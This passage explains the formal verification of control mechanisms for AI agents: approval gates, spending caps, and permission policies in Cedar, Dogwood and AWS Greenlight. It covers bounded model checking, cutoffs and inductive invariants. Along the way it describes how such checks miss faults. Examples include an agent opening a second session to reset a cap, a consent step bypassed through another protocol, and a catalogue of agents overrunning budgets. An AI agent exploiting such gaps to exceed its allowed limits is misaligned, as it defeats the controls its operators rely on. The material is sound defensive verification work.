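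One of their examples is a function that reads four bytes from memory. An agent first proposes a contract requiring a non-null address. CBMC finds a case in which fewer than four bytes are available, and the agent tightens the contract to require four readable bytes. CBMC then accepts the function, and the system checks whether the function's callers meet the new requirement.

BMC-Agent gives one of three verdicts for each function: verified clean, counterexample or inconclusive. If CBMC reports success without checking any condition, a common way to pass by accident, BMC-Agent counts the result as inconclusive. On 29 Linux driver programs that each contain a reachable error, CBMC alone found 10 errors and BMC-Agent found 18. BMC-Agent reported the other 11 programs as unknown rather than safe. Linux maintainers had merged 14 of its fixes by 23 November 2026.

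Several OpenSSL functions were verified clean. Sun and colleagues describe this as evidence that the properties hold within the loop bound and under a contract that an AI agent inferred. If the contract assumes too much about callers, a function can be verified clean and still fail when a caller breaks those assumptions.

The method has its own scaling limits. When Khan ran Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, on the real SoundGate code, it exhausted its resources on the internals of Rust's standard collections before reaching the gate's own logic.

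### Agent systems checked in 2026

Projects that enumerated models of agent software in 2026 differed widely in scale. In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write coordination protocols for 48 multi-agent tasks and checked each one with TLC. In *Agent Control Protocol*, Fernandez (2026) checked rules that admit or deny an agent's action based on the agent's earlier actions.

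| Check | Sizes | Distinct states | Search finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* | one agent, 3 actions, policy versions up to 5 | 324 | yes |
| *Pramana*, three models | audit trail of up to 6 entries | 38,563 | yes |
| *Pramana*, larger model | 2 agents, 3 claims, 2 verifiers | over 166 million | no |
| Xia and colleagues, 48 protocols | mostly 3 to 7 agents, usually up to 3 messages per channel | 30 to 7.7 million each | yes |
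| Khan, largest instance | 4 runs, 3 keys | 74,805,201 | yes |
| Fernandez, smaller ledger | 2 agents, 6 ledger entries | 27,648,560 | yes |
| Fernandez, larger ledger | 2 agents, 11 ledger entries | 4,294,930,695 | no |

EHV is a design that blocks forbidden actions while the AI is still generating them. Its invariant is that the system denies every action the current policy forbids. TLC found no violation in 324 states, fewer than SoundGate has with two runs and two keys. The model leaves out agents acting at the same time, realistic conflicts between policy updates, and unlimited sequences of policy versions. These omissions matter because EHV is meant to spread policy updates quickly across many machines, which is where timing faults would arise. The paper cites the idea that most design errors show up in small instances, but it also includes plans for an unbounded proof. The current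 check supports the logic for deciding one agent's action but provides little evidence about the distributed system.

AgentRFC also used small instances, with two or three agents and two capabilities, but to find violations. It checked five protocols, which agents use to call tools or hand work to each other, against 11 security principles and found 33 violations. It ran TLC separately for each principle because TLC normally stops at the first violation. When it modelled protocols connected through a shared bridge, 20 of 21 rules failed. In one case, an action that needs the user's consent under one protocol can go through another protocol that has no consent step.

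Using a small instance loses little in this kind of work, because a fault that occurs with two agents normally remains possible with two hundred. *AgentRFC* notes in its limits section that finding no violation at these sizes guarantees nothing about larger ones. Some of the 33 violations involve properties that a protocol never promised, so the paper labels each finding by whether the protocol's own text requires the property.

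Xia and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, write each protocol and repair it using TLC's counterexamples. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 needed one to four repairs. Most failures were deadlocks, in which the agents wait for each other forever. In a typical one, a coordinating agent finishes after the expected number of messages, then another agent's tool call fails and that agent sends its message again, but no agent is left to receive it.

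How these models enforce their limits matters as much as the limits themselves. If a message queue grows past its limit, TLC reports a violation, so a passing check cannot have skipped such executions. *Pramana* instead caps its audit trail with a constraint, and TLC stops exploring beyond that cap.

Five of the 29 repairs in *TraceFix* lowered a queue limit or simplified how the model handled retries because TLC had run out of time. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that this narrows what the check covers. They also did not check liveness, and their runtime monitor doesn't force agents to follow the verified order of steps. In a comparison on 15 tasks, verified protocols reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%.

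Fernandez's results show how a limit can distort a check. In the smaller run, TLC reported that an agent sending a flood of requests might never face a denial. This happened because the ledger, the shared record of requests, was limited to six entries. Two agents could fill it before either had made the four requests that trigger the defence, and once it was full nothing more could happen. Fernandez then raised the limit to 11. That search ran for 10.5 hours and found no violation before it stopped, having filled the disk with 584 gigabytes of data.

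Fernandez sums up the result as "safety in all executions" for any number of agents. This contradicts the paper's list of limitations, which includes the lack of any proof for unbounded executions. The larger search does not establish the claim even for two agents and 11 entries, because it never finished.

A complete search that finds no violations can still mislead if the model is too restrictive to allow any. The usual test is to break the design on purpose and see whether the search finds violations. *RECEIPT* (2026), which concerns agents that send commands to running programs, checked seven properties with and without its protective rules. Five failed without the rules, and none failed with them. The paper also ran a separately written search program alongside TLC, and their results matched on every configuration, which makes an error in either checker less likely. To make sure that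 the rules had not blocked everything, it checked that legitimate actions, such as interrupting a program, could still happen.

Enumeration can also run on the software itself. *Secure Formal Raising* (2026) describes a search that calls the unchanged C code of a permit system with every grant, revocation and clock tick within the search's bounds. The paper states that the search does not prove the C code correct.

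Using a second checker or planting a fault does not show that the rule is the right one. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (2026) explored 4,608 settings of a small program that checks agents' permissions, approvals and quotas. The search reached 203,712 states, with at most two operations in each execution. The paper leaves it to a separate review to determine whether the specification expresses the intended security policy.

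## When a bounded check is enough

Khan's largest search of the approval gate stopped at four runs and three keys. The usual reason for trusting such a search is the small-scope hypothesis, named by Daniel Jackson, who designed the modelling language Alloy. Under this hypothesis, most faults in a design show up in some small instance, so checking every case up to a small size catches more faults than testing a selection of large cases.

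The reasoning behind a bounded check is that a fault usually needs only a few things to interact, such as two racing payments or a cancellation that arrives during a pause. The fault that TLC found in the early version of SoundGate needed one run, one key and two steps.

The validator for Bosque, a programming language designed for automated checking, relies on this hypothesis. It translates a program into a formula, and the solver Z3 looks for an input that triggers an error. If lists can have any length and no error exists, Z3 may search forever. The validator therefore limits lists to a few elements, three in the project's worked example, but does not restrict their values. The search then always ends, either with a failing input or a proof that no small input fails.

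A developer claimed that removing a row from a simple in-memory database always leaves fewer rows than before. Z3 found a counterexample, an empty table, which has no row to remove. After the developer changed the claim to "never more rows than before", the validator found no failure in any small database. A separate check of every operation on a sample database found that the code accepted new rows of the wrong length.

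The Bosque developers argue that a project always has more faults than it can fix, and that the ones worth fixing are those users are likely to hit, which small inputs tend to trigger. This argument suits a database, where a table of three rows runs much the same code as a table of three million. It suits agent control software less well, because a company with fifty agents routinely operates beyond those small sizes.

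The small-scope hypothesis, that most design faults show up in small cases, is an observation, not a theorem. For any size of check, someone can write a design that fails only above that size, for example by using an ordinary spending limit.

### A limit that holds for ten agents

Suppose several agents share a budget of 100, and each may spend 10, once. An agent first reserves its payment and then makes it.

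```
Reserve(agent):
    if agent is idle and spent + 10 ≤ 100:
        agent becomes reserved

Pay(agent):
    if agent is reserved:
        agent becomes paid
        spent increases by 10
```

The rule is that spent never exceeds 100. The fault is in Reserve, which counts the money that agents have spent but ignores the money that others have reserved.

Each agent is idle, reserved or paid, so ten agents have 3^10 = 59,049 states. TLC can search them all and will find no violation, because ten payments of 10 come to exactly 100.

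With eleven agents, the total can exceed the limit. All eleven reserve while spent is still 0, then all eleven pay, and the total reaches 110. The shortest path to this state takes 22 steps because each of the eleven payments needs its own reservation. Of the 177,147 states that eleven agents can reach, this is the only one that exceeds the limit. It is also the farthest from the start, so a breadth-first search finds it last. Apalache checks ten steps by default, so it would miss this state.

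The check with ten agents does not test the guard. When one of ten agents asks to reserve, at most nine others have paid, so spent is at most 90 and the guard lets the agent through. Deleting the budget condition would leave the same 59,049 states. A modeller can detect this by having TLC check the claim that the budget never turns an agent away, which should produce a counterexample. With ten agents TLC confirms the claim, so the instance is too small to test the limit.

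A defender of the small-scope hypothesis can reasonably reply that the instance had few agents but kept a full-sized budget. With a budget of 20, three agents break the limit in 6 steps, and the whole search covers 27 states. The resulting path has the same pattern as the one with eleven agents and is easier to read.

The reply is correct about this fault, and it gives a useful rule, which is to reduce the limits along with the number of agents until a few agents can reach them. But the modeller has to know which numbers to reduce. Here only the ratio of the budget to one payment matters. A real runtime also has retry counts, queue lengths and timeouts, and shrinking one of them can hide a fault that depends on another. Fernandez's six-entry ledger had that problem, because it filled up before either agent could trigger the defence under test.

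### One router, one run

The developers of the MongoDB database had model checked a TLA+ specification of its transactions. While preparing that specification as a proof task for *TLAPS-Bench*, an AI agent found a violation of snapshot isolation that the model checking had missed. Snapshot isolation requires each transaction to see the database as it stood at one moment. Clients reach the servers holding the data through processes called routers. The specification incorrectly allowed one transaction to use two routers with different read timestamps, so the transaction could see data from two different moments.

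The model checking had used a configuration with one router, where this mismatch cannot occur, so a longer search or more transactions would not have exposed it. The error was one of 46 specification issues that the benchmark's developers found while building their tasks, and 35 of those now have fixes.

An approval gate that identifies effects by key alone can hide a fault in the same way. Once a second run's held effect has replaced the first's, a person who approves the first request after reading it releases the second, which nobody has read. This violation takes three steps: two submissions and a decision.

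With only one run, the key alone identifies the pair (run, key), so the faulty gate behaves like the correct one. TLC could search the 1,107,627 states of one run with ten keys without finding the fault, but two runs and one key are enough to show it.

Both faults fit Jackson's hypothesis, since two of something were enough to trigger each one. But the hypothesis doesn't determine which small instance to check, and the MongoDB configuration was too small in the one place where size mattered. Checking a set with one element can't reveal faults that need two elements to interact, so a model should have at least two of everything unless someone can explain why one is enough.

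### Sizes that settle all larger ones

For some designs, a finite check provably covers every case. A completeness threshold is a number of steps that is enough to check for executions of any length. In the spending limit, every step moves one agent forward, from idle to reserved or from reserved to paid. With n agents, no execution can have more than 2n steps, so a bounded check of 22 steps covers every execution with eleven agents. For the simplified approval gate with R runs and K keys, the farthest state is R × (2K + 1) steps from the start, which is 28 for four runs and three keys. Both thresholds can be worked out from the design without enumerating any states.

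A cutoff covers the number of objects. It is an instance size at which a finite check provably settles all larger sizes. For the budget of 100, the cutoff is eleven agents, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose that some larger number of agents, say 500, can break the limit. Take an execution in which they do, and stop it at the payment that raises the total from 100 to 110.
2. By then, exactly eleven agents have paid. Delete every step of the other 489.
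3. The remaining steps still form an execution. Deleting steps can only lower the amount spent at each moment, and if Reserve accepts an agent when more is spent, it also accepts the agent when less is spent.
4. Eleven agents can therefore break the limit by themselves.

So if a complete search with eleven agents finds no violation, no number of agents can break that limit. The proof uses only the fact that one agent's activity never makes it easier for another to reserve, so it also works for a corrected guard that counts reservations. It would fail if an agent could add money to the budget, because another agent's reservation might depend on a step that the proof deletes.

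Symmetry makes the check at the cutoff practical. The agents are interchangeable, so the model can keep counts of how many are idle, how many have reserved and how many have paid, instead of recording which agents have paid.

| Budget | Cutoff | States, agent by agent | States, as three counts | Shortest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 agents | 27 | 10 | 6 steps |
| 100 | 11 agents | 177,147 | 78 | 22 steps |
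| 1,000 | 101 agents | about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 5,253 | 202 steps |

Symmetry only reduces the work of checking each size, while the deletion argument extends the result to every number of agents. The cutoff also rises with the budget, so no single search covers every budget, and covering them all requires a general proof.

There is also no general way to find cutoffs. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every family of finite systems, whether a rule holds at all sizes. A system with n agents can simulate n steps of an arbitrary computer program and break the rule if the program stops within those steps, so checking all sizes would mean deciding whether the program ever stops, which is impossible in general. Each cutoff therefore needs its own proof, for one design or a restricted class of designs.

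### Following one effect through the gate

The approval gate's cutoff is one run and one key, much smaller than the spending limit's, because no effect depends on a shared total.

The proof tracks only one effect, with run r and key k, through an instance of any size. Five yes-or-no facts describe this effect, one for each of the gate's sets. These facts are also the entire state of the smallest instance, which has nine reachable states.

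The projection lemma states that if we record only these five facts during any execution of a large gate, we get an execution of the smallest gate, apart from steps where nothing changes. The proof goes through the start and each kind of step:

- **Start.** All five sets are empty, so all five facts are "no", as in the smallest gate.
- **Submit or Decide for (r, k).** The gate reads only the five facts and changes nothing else, so the smallest gate can take the same step.
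- **Submit or Decide for any other pair.** The gate adds or removes a different pair, so the five facts stay the same.
- **Cancel or Close for r.** The five facts change exactly as in the smallest gate. The run's other keys change too, but the five facts do not include them.
- **Cancel or Close for another run.** The five facts stay the same.

So whatever happens elsewhere in the gate, each effect moves only among the nine states. TLC checks 54 steps from those states, and the gate returns RELEASE in only two of them. One is a submission that needs no approval, made when nothing has happened to the effect or its run. The other is an approving decision on a pending effect. In both cases the effect had not already been released or rejected, and its run had not been cancelled or closed, so all four properties hold. By the lemma, they hold for every effect in every instance, including the one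 with ten runs and ten keys that is too large to enumerate.

The lemma uses induction on the number of steps to show that each effect starts in one of the nine states and that no step takes it out of them. "Every effect is in one of the nine states" is therefore an inductive invariant for a gate of any size. Enumeration found the invariant, which is usually the hardest part, and the case analysis proved it.

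The case analysis also shows which changes to the gate would break the argument. In the gate that identifies effects by key alone, a submission from another run can change this run's entry, so the third case fails. The same happens if the gate holds at most twenty requests at a time, because a request from one run can take the last place and cause the gate to refuse one from another run. A rule that connects two effects, such as allowing a refund only after the customer's return has been recorded, requires following both effects together.

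The lemma fails when agents share a budget. Every payment changes `spent`, and every reservation depends on it, so no agent's progress is independent of the others. Following one agent still proves that it pays at most once, but gives no information about the total, which depends on all the agents.

### Permission rules without memory

Many permission rules depend only on the current request. For example, "Allow refunds under 500" gives the same answer whatever the agent did earlier. For such rules, the proof only has to show that any single request they allow meets some condition. It needs no induction over steps, because a claim that holds for every request also holds at every step of any sequence.

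A solver checks such a claim by searching for a request that the rules allow but that fails the condition. AWS explains that a solver either proves a formula true for all values of its variables or returns a counterexample. One query can therefore cover infinitely many requests.

Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a verifier of this kind for the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing rules. For example, Kubernetes, which many companies use to run their software, uses CEL rules to determine which requests it accepts. Google presents the verifier as a check on rules that AI agents write or rewrite.

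In one example, an engineer believes that every port is either above 1024 or at most 80, and the verifier returns port 81 as a counterexample. In another, an agent drops a pair of brackets while simplifying a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 only in production. The new rule also allows port 443 outside production, and the verifier returns that case.

The most relevant example for an approval gate is a policy that decides which programs may run. It must refuse any request with neither an approval nor an administrator behind it, but its first line admits privileged programs into production before the later lines check for either. The verifier finds a privileged production request with no approval, from a user who belongs to no group. A test suite would catch this only if somebody had thought to include that combination.

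The CEL verifier reports "Inconclusive" if a possible fault depends on a custom function that it cannot interpret. It checks nested data, such as lists inside lists, only to a depth that the user sets. Google advertises certainty "across the infinite spectrum of inputs", which is fair for port numbers but too strong for rules about deeply nested data.

AWS uses the same approach for agents' tool calls, with a policy language named Cedar. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that Cedar leaves out loops and stateful operations, so every policy can be translated into a formula. A gateway between the agent and its tools runs the policies and refuses any call that no policy permits. The solver again treats the model as an arbitrary caller and considers every value of the order quantity and product that the model supplies. The customer's tier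 comes from a login token that the model cannot change.

When an administrator attaches policies to a gateway, Cedar's analysis checks them together. Policies that look sensible on their own can still conflict. For example, one might permit refunds under $100 for gold customers while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. In Cedar, a forbid overrides a permit, so the first policy never allows a refund.

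The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy set. In AWS's example, the original policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, except for limited-edition products. An administrator changes the exception to cover limited-edition products only in orders of more than 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The analysis labels the new version "more permissive".

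These checks are fast. *Neha Rungta's 2022 CAV keynote*, from Amazon Science, describes Zelkova, an older AWS tool that analyses access policies in this way. Zelkova sends each question to several solvers at once and uses the first answer, which takes from a couple of hundred milliseconds to tens of seconds.

A rule that doesn't track earlier actions cannot limit a total. If a Cedar policy permits refunds under $500, an agent can make a hundred refunds of $400. Proving that the total stays under a cap again requires reasoning about sequences of steps.

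### Rules about sequences of calls

AWS addresses this limit with Dogwood, a policy language that extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent has already done. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier approval or keep a running total below a threshold. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not work on these conditions. AWS made Dogwood a separate language so that policies written purely in Cedar can still be analyzed.

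The Dogwood announcement describes a policy with the same fault as the faulty spending limit. The policy caps transfers at $5,000 but adds up only those that have settled. If three transfers of $2,000 arrive together, none has settled yet, so the policy allows all three. If it added up requests instead, it would deny the third. The violation takes six steps (three requests and three settlements), as it does with a budget of 20 and three agents. A model with three transfers would have exposed this real fault, which supports the small-scope hypothesis.

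Even the corrected version covers only one session, a series of calls under one identifier. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the caller supplies the identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. An agent that could open a second session could therefore spend up to the cap again. A model with one session would not show this violation, just as a model with one router did not show the fault in MongoDB's specification.

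AWS Greenlight, a preview service that Amazon announced in December 2026, is meant to do more than Cedar's analysis of single requests. Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026) says it uses automated reasoning to prove mathematically that agents stay within bounds. A language model drafts rules from a company's procedures and past tool calls, and people review them. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that the service flags conflicting rules and finds paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. It then blocks any tool call that breaks an approved policy. Support for systems with several agents is planned but not yet available.

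For a rule about sequences, the question is whether Greenlight's proof covers sequences of any length. ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, told the company's annual conference that the logic leaves an agent no way to break a specified rule. Shawn Bice, the AWS vice president for AI services, said more specifically that the service should verify all possible combinations of an agent's actions within a specified model, according to UA.News' *Amazon’s AWS cloud division launches Greenlight service to control AI agents*.

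The Czech report *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (Computertrends) says that Bice described finding no counterexample in the explored paths as a mathematical proof. He limited the claim to the rules and system the customer had modelled.

None of these accounts gives a maximum length for the sequences or rules one out, so "all combinations" could mean a complete search of a finite model, a bounded search up to some number of calls, or a proof that covers any length. The phrase "explored paths" suggests a search, but it does not show whether it stops at a fixed depth. The difference does not matter for rules about single requests, but for a spending cap it could determine whether the service finds the fault.

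A customer could estimate how many steps Greenlight searches by giving it a deliberately faulty cap. In this test, one agent makes parallel payments of 10, and the rule counts only settled payments. Exposing the fault takes 6 steps with a cap of 20, 22 steps with a cap of 100, and 202 steps with a cap of 1,000. If Greenlight flags the fault at 20 but misses it at 100, its search probably stops somewhere between 6 and 22 steps. If it flags both, its search reaches at least 22 steps, but it could still miss the fault at 1,000. Greenlight may also be unable to analyse such a rule, because the rule depends on earlier calls, which Cedar's own analysis does not cover.

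## Finding an inductive invariant by hand

Enumeration supplied the inductive invariant for the approval gate. A search of one run and one key found nine states, and a short case analysis showed that every effect in a larger gate stays within them. This worked because no effect in the gate depends on any other. When agents share a budget, no small instance gives such a list, so somebody has to construct the invariant by hand. The usual method is to start with the safety rule and add a fact each time a step breaks the current candidate.

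### The procedure

1. Take the rule as the first candidate.
2. Try every possible step from every state that satisfies the candidate, reachable or not.
3. If every step leads to another state that satisfies the candidate, stop. What remains is to check that the starting states satisfy the candidate and that the candidate implies the rule.
4. If some step leads to a state that breaks the candidate, look at the state before that step and find out whether any execution reaches it.
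5. If an execution reaches it, the software has a fault or an added fact is false. If none does, add a fact that excludes the state and go back to step 2.

*Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference* (Schultz, 2022) reports that, for many practical protocols, the finished invariant consists of the rule and a list of much smaller facts. Each fact must be true in every reachable state but need not be inductive by itself, so TLC can quickly test a new fact, before anything is built on it, by checking it as an ordinary invariant on a small instance.

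TLC can carry out step 2 on very small instances, and Lamport advises starting with the tiniest model, which will probably expose the mistakes in a first attempt. When a larger model has too many states to list, TLC can start from a random sample of them. Lamport tried this on five specifications. In three old ones, sampling showed that invariants Lamport had believed to be inductive were not. In the other two, it found errors that Lamport had planted. On a model of Paxos, an algorithm that lets several computers agree on a value, six of ten tries found an error in about 17 minutes, although the model was too large for an ordinary TLC search. Sampling can find counterexamples, but finding none does not prove that an invariant is inductive.

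No algorithm can carry out step 4 for every system. An ordinary search from the start may reach the state, in which case the path it prints is a fault report. Otherwise, a person can work backwards and ask which step could have produced the state. If no step could, the reason is usually the fact missing from the invariant.

*TLAPS-Bench* has an example from etcd, a database whose servers elect a leader using the Raft algorithm. The rule is that no two servers lead in the same term, which is a numbered election period. Since the rule does not mention votes, a one-step check can start from a state in which one server already leads and a second has enough votes to become leader in the same term, and the next step can then break the rule. The finished proof, written by an AI agent, adds that every leader has votes from a quorum, a group large enough that any two such groups share a member, and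 that each voter supports at most one candidate per term. Two leaders in one term would need a voter who had voted for both, which the one-vote limit rules out.

### The approval gate

A natural first candidate for the gate is a consistency check on its own records:

**I1.** No effect is both released and rejected.

The five yes-or-no facts that describe one effect allow 32 combinations, of which executions reach nine. I1 holds in 24 of the 32. Each of those 24 has six possible steps, which makes 144 one-step checks, and two of them fail.

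In one failure, the effect is pending and rejected, its run is open, and a person approves the effect. The gate moves the effect from pending to released, so it is now both released and rejected. In the other, the effect is pending and released, and a person rejects it.

Working backwards shows that neither starting state can occur. Only two kinds of step could make an effect both pending and rejected. Submit could add a rejected effect to pending, but it refuses anything in rejected. Decide could add a pending effect to rejected, but it takes the effect out of pending first. The same argument works for an effect that is both pending and released. Both arguments rest on one fact about the gate:

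**I2.** A pending effect is undecided, so it is in neither released nor rejected.

With I2 added, 16 combinations remain. All 96 steps from them lead to states that satisfy both I1 and I2, so the candidate is now inductive.

I2 matters more than I1 for the gate's four rules. An approving Decide releases whatever is in pending without checking the other two sets, so only I2 guarantees that it never releases an effect that a person has already rejected or that has already gone out.

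Khan includes a third part:

**I3.** A closed run keeps no per-identity state, so none of its effects is pending, released or rejected.

Khan describes I3 as the part that makes the induction work when a run closes. In the simplified gate, Close preserves I1 and I2 without I3, because it only removes entries from the three sets. I3 becomes necessary if the code relies on Close having emptied pending. For example, a programmer might delete the check on closed runs from Decide because a closed run has nothing left to decide. The rule that nothing leaves a closed run would then fail its one-step check from a state where a closed run still has a pending effect. I3 excludes that state, and every step of the altered gate still preserves I3.

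Khan's own tests gave a similar result. When Khan weakened the check on cancelled and closed runs in this part of Decide, exhaustive single-threaded tests did not distinguish the weakened check from the original, because Cancel and Close had already emptied pending. A test that raced a decision against a cancellation detected the change.

In TLA+, the whole invariant is short:

```
released ∩ rejected = {}                           I1
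pending ∩ (released ∪ rejected) = {}               I2
for every r in closed and every key k:
    ⟨r, k⟩ ∉ pending ∪ released ∪ rejected         I3
```

Ten of the 32 combinations satisfy all three parts, and executions reach nine of them. In the tenth, an effect is pending although its run is cancelled. This never happens because Cancel empties pending, but the invariant doesn't need to exclude it. Decide refuses everything from a cancelled run, so the state leads to no violation.

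### Counting releases

The gate's sets are enough to enforce "released at most once", even though Close deletes entries from released. To prove this, a modeller adds a counter to the model for each effect. It starts at 0 and goes up by 1 whenever the gate answers RELEASE for that effect. No guard reads the counter, so the model can take the same steps with or without it, and the real gate doesn't need one. Such a counter is a history variable, also called a ghost variable.

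The procedure starts again with the new rule, "no counter exceeds 1". Submit can break this rule from a state where an effect's counter is 1, its run is open, and it is in none of the sets, because Submit would release the effect and raise the counter to 2. No execution reaches the starting state, because the gate records every release. The missing fact seems to be that every effect whose counter is 1 is in the released set.

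The next round of checks breaks that fact. An agent submits an effect, the gate releases it, and then the run closes. The counter is still 1, but Close has removed the effect from released. This state is reachable in two steps, yet the gate has done nothing wrong. The added fact was false, and its correct form is:

**Counter fact.** Every counter is 0 or 1. If it is 1, the effect is in released or its run is closed.

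Every action preserves this version. Submit releases an effect only if it is not in released and its run is not closed. By the counter fact, the counter must then be 0, so it becomes 1 as the effect enters released. An approving Decide acts on a pending effect of an open run. By I2, the effect is not in released, so the counter must be 0 here too. Cancel does not change the counter, released, or closed. Close removes the effect from released but puts its run in closed.

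The whole proof is a grid with a row for each fact and a column for each action. Each cell gives the reason the action preserves the fact.

| | Submit | Decide | Cancel | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | guard | I2 | no change | only removes entries |
| I2 | guard | removes from pending first | only removes entries | only removes entries |
| I3 | guard | guard | only removes entries | removes the run's entries |
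| Counter fact | guard | guard and I2 | no change | run is now closed |

Only two of the 16 cells need a fact other than the one in their own row, and both need I2. The same device works for rejections, where a flag that records whether a person has ever rejected an effect turns "a rejected effect never goes out later" into a statement about one state.

On larger systems the grid takes much more work. *Formalising CXL Cache Coherence* (2024) reports a proof about CXL, a standard that lets processors and attached devices share memory. The team showed fairly easily that the invariant held at the start and implied the rule, but found it hard to show that every step preserved it. When the proof of one cell failed, they devised a new fact to repair it. The new fact added a row of cells, any of which could fail and require another fact. They also had to recheck the whole grid after each addition,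 because they could not predict which existing proofs it would break. The paper describes the process as taking a great deal of machine time and human effort.

### Two faults in the real gate

The two faults that Khan found in early versions of SoundGate each appear as a single failed cell in the grid.

The early Submit did not check whether an effect was already pending. Suppose an effect is waiting for a decision and nothing else has happened. If the agent submits the effect again with approval switched off, the early gate releases it and leaves the old entry in pending. The effect is then both pending and released, which breaks I2. If a person approves the stale entry in the next step, the gate releases the effect a second time, which breaks the rule itself.

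The second fault is the late rejection of an effect already released. It leaves the effect both released and rejected, which breaks I1. Verus flagged the same step independently of TLC. This fault does not release anything twice, because the gate refuses every later submission of that effect, but it leaves a record that a person rejected a payment that went out. The repaired gate refuses any late decision on a released effect, whether approval or rejection.

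In both cases the system can reach the state before the bad step in one step from the start. Any added fact that excluded this state would therefore be false in a reachable state, so the only remedy is to change the gate.

Elsewhere in the paper, Khan mentions an ordering bug in how the gate deleted the records of closed runs. The counter fact shows why the order matters. If Close deleted the records in one step and marked the run as closed in the next, then between the two steps a counter would be 1, the effect would not be in released and the run would still be open. A submission arriving then would go out a second time.

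### The proof for any number of runs and keys

Khan's TLAPS proof uses I1 to I3 together as its invariant. All 68 proof obligations passed, and the proof covers any number of runs and keys. It has one lemma per action, and the four rules follow from the invariant as theorems.

*Specification and Verification with the TLA+ Trifecta* (2022) explains that once a TLAPS proof shows that the invariant holds at the start and that every step preserves it, a temporal logic prover automatically derives that the invariant always holds.

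Nearly all the work is in showing that every step preserves the invariant. For all but simple systems, an automatic prover cannot prove this as a single claim, so the person writing the proof divides it, usually by action and by fact, as in the grid. *TLA+ Proofs* (2012) shows this on a small example. The person writing the proof has to tell TLAPS which facts to use and which definitions to expand. At one point, one of the provers fails on a claim that another then proves.

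To prove I1 for every run, we consider one arbitrary effect and one arbitrary step. As in the case analysis of the nine states, steps that concern other effects leave the chosen one unchanged, and the grid covers the remaining steps.

A failed obligation gives much less information than a counterexample from TLC. The claim may be false, it may need a fact missing from the proof, or it may be too hard for the provers. It therefore makes sense to run the procedure on a tiny instance first, where every failure comes with a specific state, and to start the TLAPS proof once no failures remain.

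### The spending limit

The faulty spending limit in the previous section counted the money already spent and ignored what other agents had reserved. A corrected version counts both. It also allows payments of any size, lets each agent pay as often as it likes, and lets an agent give up a reservation:

```
Reserve(agent, amount):
    if reserved[agent] = 0 and amount > 0
       and spent + all reservations + amount ≤ 100:
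        reserved[agent] becomes amount

Pay(agent):
    spent increases by reserved[agent]
    reserved[agent] becomes 0

Drop(agent):
    reserved[agent] becomes 0
```

The rule that spent is at most 100 fails its one-step check. If spent is 98 and one agent has reserved 5, Pay takes spent to 103. The corrected guard would have blocked that reservation, so this state cannot occur.

The invariant has to limit spent plus all the reservations together. Requiring only that spent plus any one agent's reservation is at most 100 would exclude the state, and it is true in every reachable state, but it is not inductive. Suppose spent is 90 and two agents have each reserved 10. Each agent meets the requirement, but when the first one pays, spent becomes 100 while the second still holds 10, which makes 110.

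**Total fact.** Spent plus all reservations is at most 100.

Reserve and Pay both preserve this, but the candidate is still incomplete because it allows negative reservations. If spent is 150 and one agent has reserved −50, the total is 100, so the total fact holds even though the rule does not. Drop can also break the total fact, since giving up a reservation of −50 raises the total by 50.

**Sign fact.** No reservation is negative.

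The two facts together are inductive, and the proof takes five lines:

1. At the start, spent and all reservations are 0, so the total is 0.
2. Reserve raises the total by a positive amount, and its guard checks that the new total is at most 100.
3. Pay moves an amount from reserved to spent, so the total stays the same.
4. Drop lowers the total or leaves it unchanged, because no reservation is negative.
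5. Spent is the total minus the reservations. Since no reservation is negative, spent is at most the total, which is at most 100.

The argument does not depend on the number of agents, the number of payments, or their sizes, and it holds for any budget in place of 100. The finite check in the previous section needed a larger instance for each larger budget.

The sign fact also depends on the guard requiring amount > 0, which a programmer could easily leave out. Without that check, an agent could reserve −50 after the others had spent the whole 100. The total would fall to 50, a second agent could reserve and pay 50, and spent would reach 150. The arbitrary-caller model includes this case because it lets an AI request any amount.

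### What the faulty guard does to the proof

The faulty guard checks only that spent plus the new amount is at most 100. Suppose spent is 90, one agent has reserved 10, and a second agent asks for 10. The total is 100, so the total fact holds. The guard adds 90 and 10 and accepts, and the total becomes 110. This check fails with two or more agents. It passes with one agent, correctly, because there is no other agent's reservation to ignore.

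In the earlier version, each agent could pay 10 only once, and enumeration found no violation until there were eleven agents. The one-step check fails with two agents because it does not have to reach the bad state from the initial state.

With two agents that pay 10 once each, spent can never be 90, so the state is unreachable and the failure does not by itself show that the guard is faulty. Step 5 of the procedure then requires a fact that excludes this state. The obvious one is that spent equals 10 times the number of agents that have paid. With this fact added and the number of agents fixed at ten or fewer, the induction succeeds, because ten payments of 10 cannot exceed 100.

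If the number of agents is left open, the check still fails. In the new counterexample, nine agents have paid, one has reserved and one asks to reserve. An execution reaches this state in 19 steps, so the fault is real. The induction found this eleven-agent violation without anyone having to guess the number of agents.

The check also fails if the guard is correct but reads the total in one step and records the reservation in another. If two agents both read 90 and then each reserve 10, the total reaches 110, so the design needs a lock or a database transaction that makes reading the total and recording the reservation a single step.

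This happens in practice. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026), who also wrote SoundGate, collected 63 confirmed cases of AI agents overrunning their budgets. Khan reproduced a race between agents that share a budget, a pattern documented in 11 entries of the study's catalogue. The careless version exceeded its limit in all 30 runs. Three disciplined versions, including a Python counter with a proper lock, each stayed within the limit in all 30 runs.

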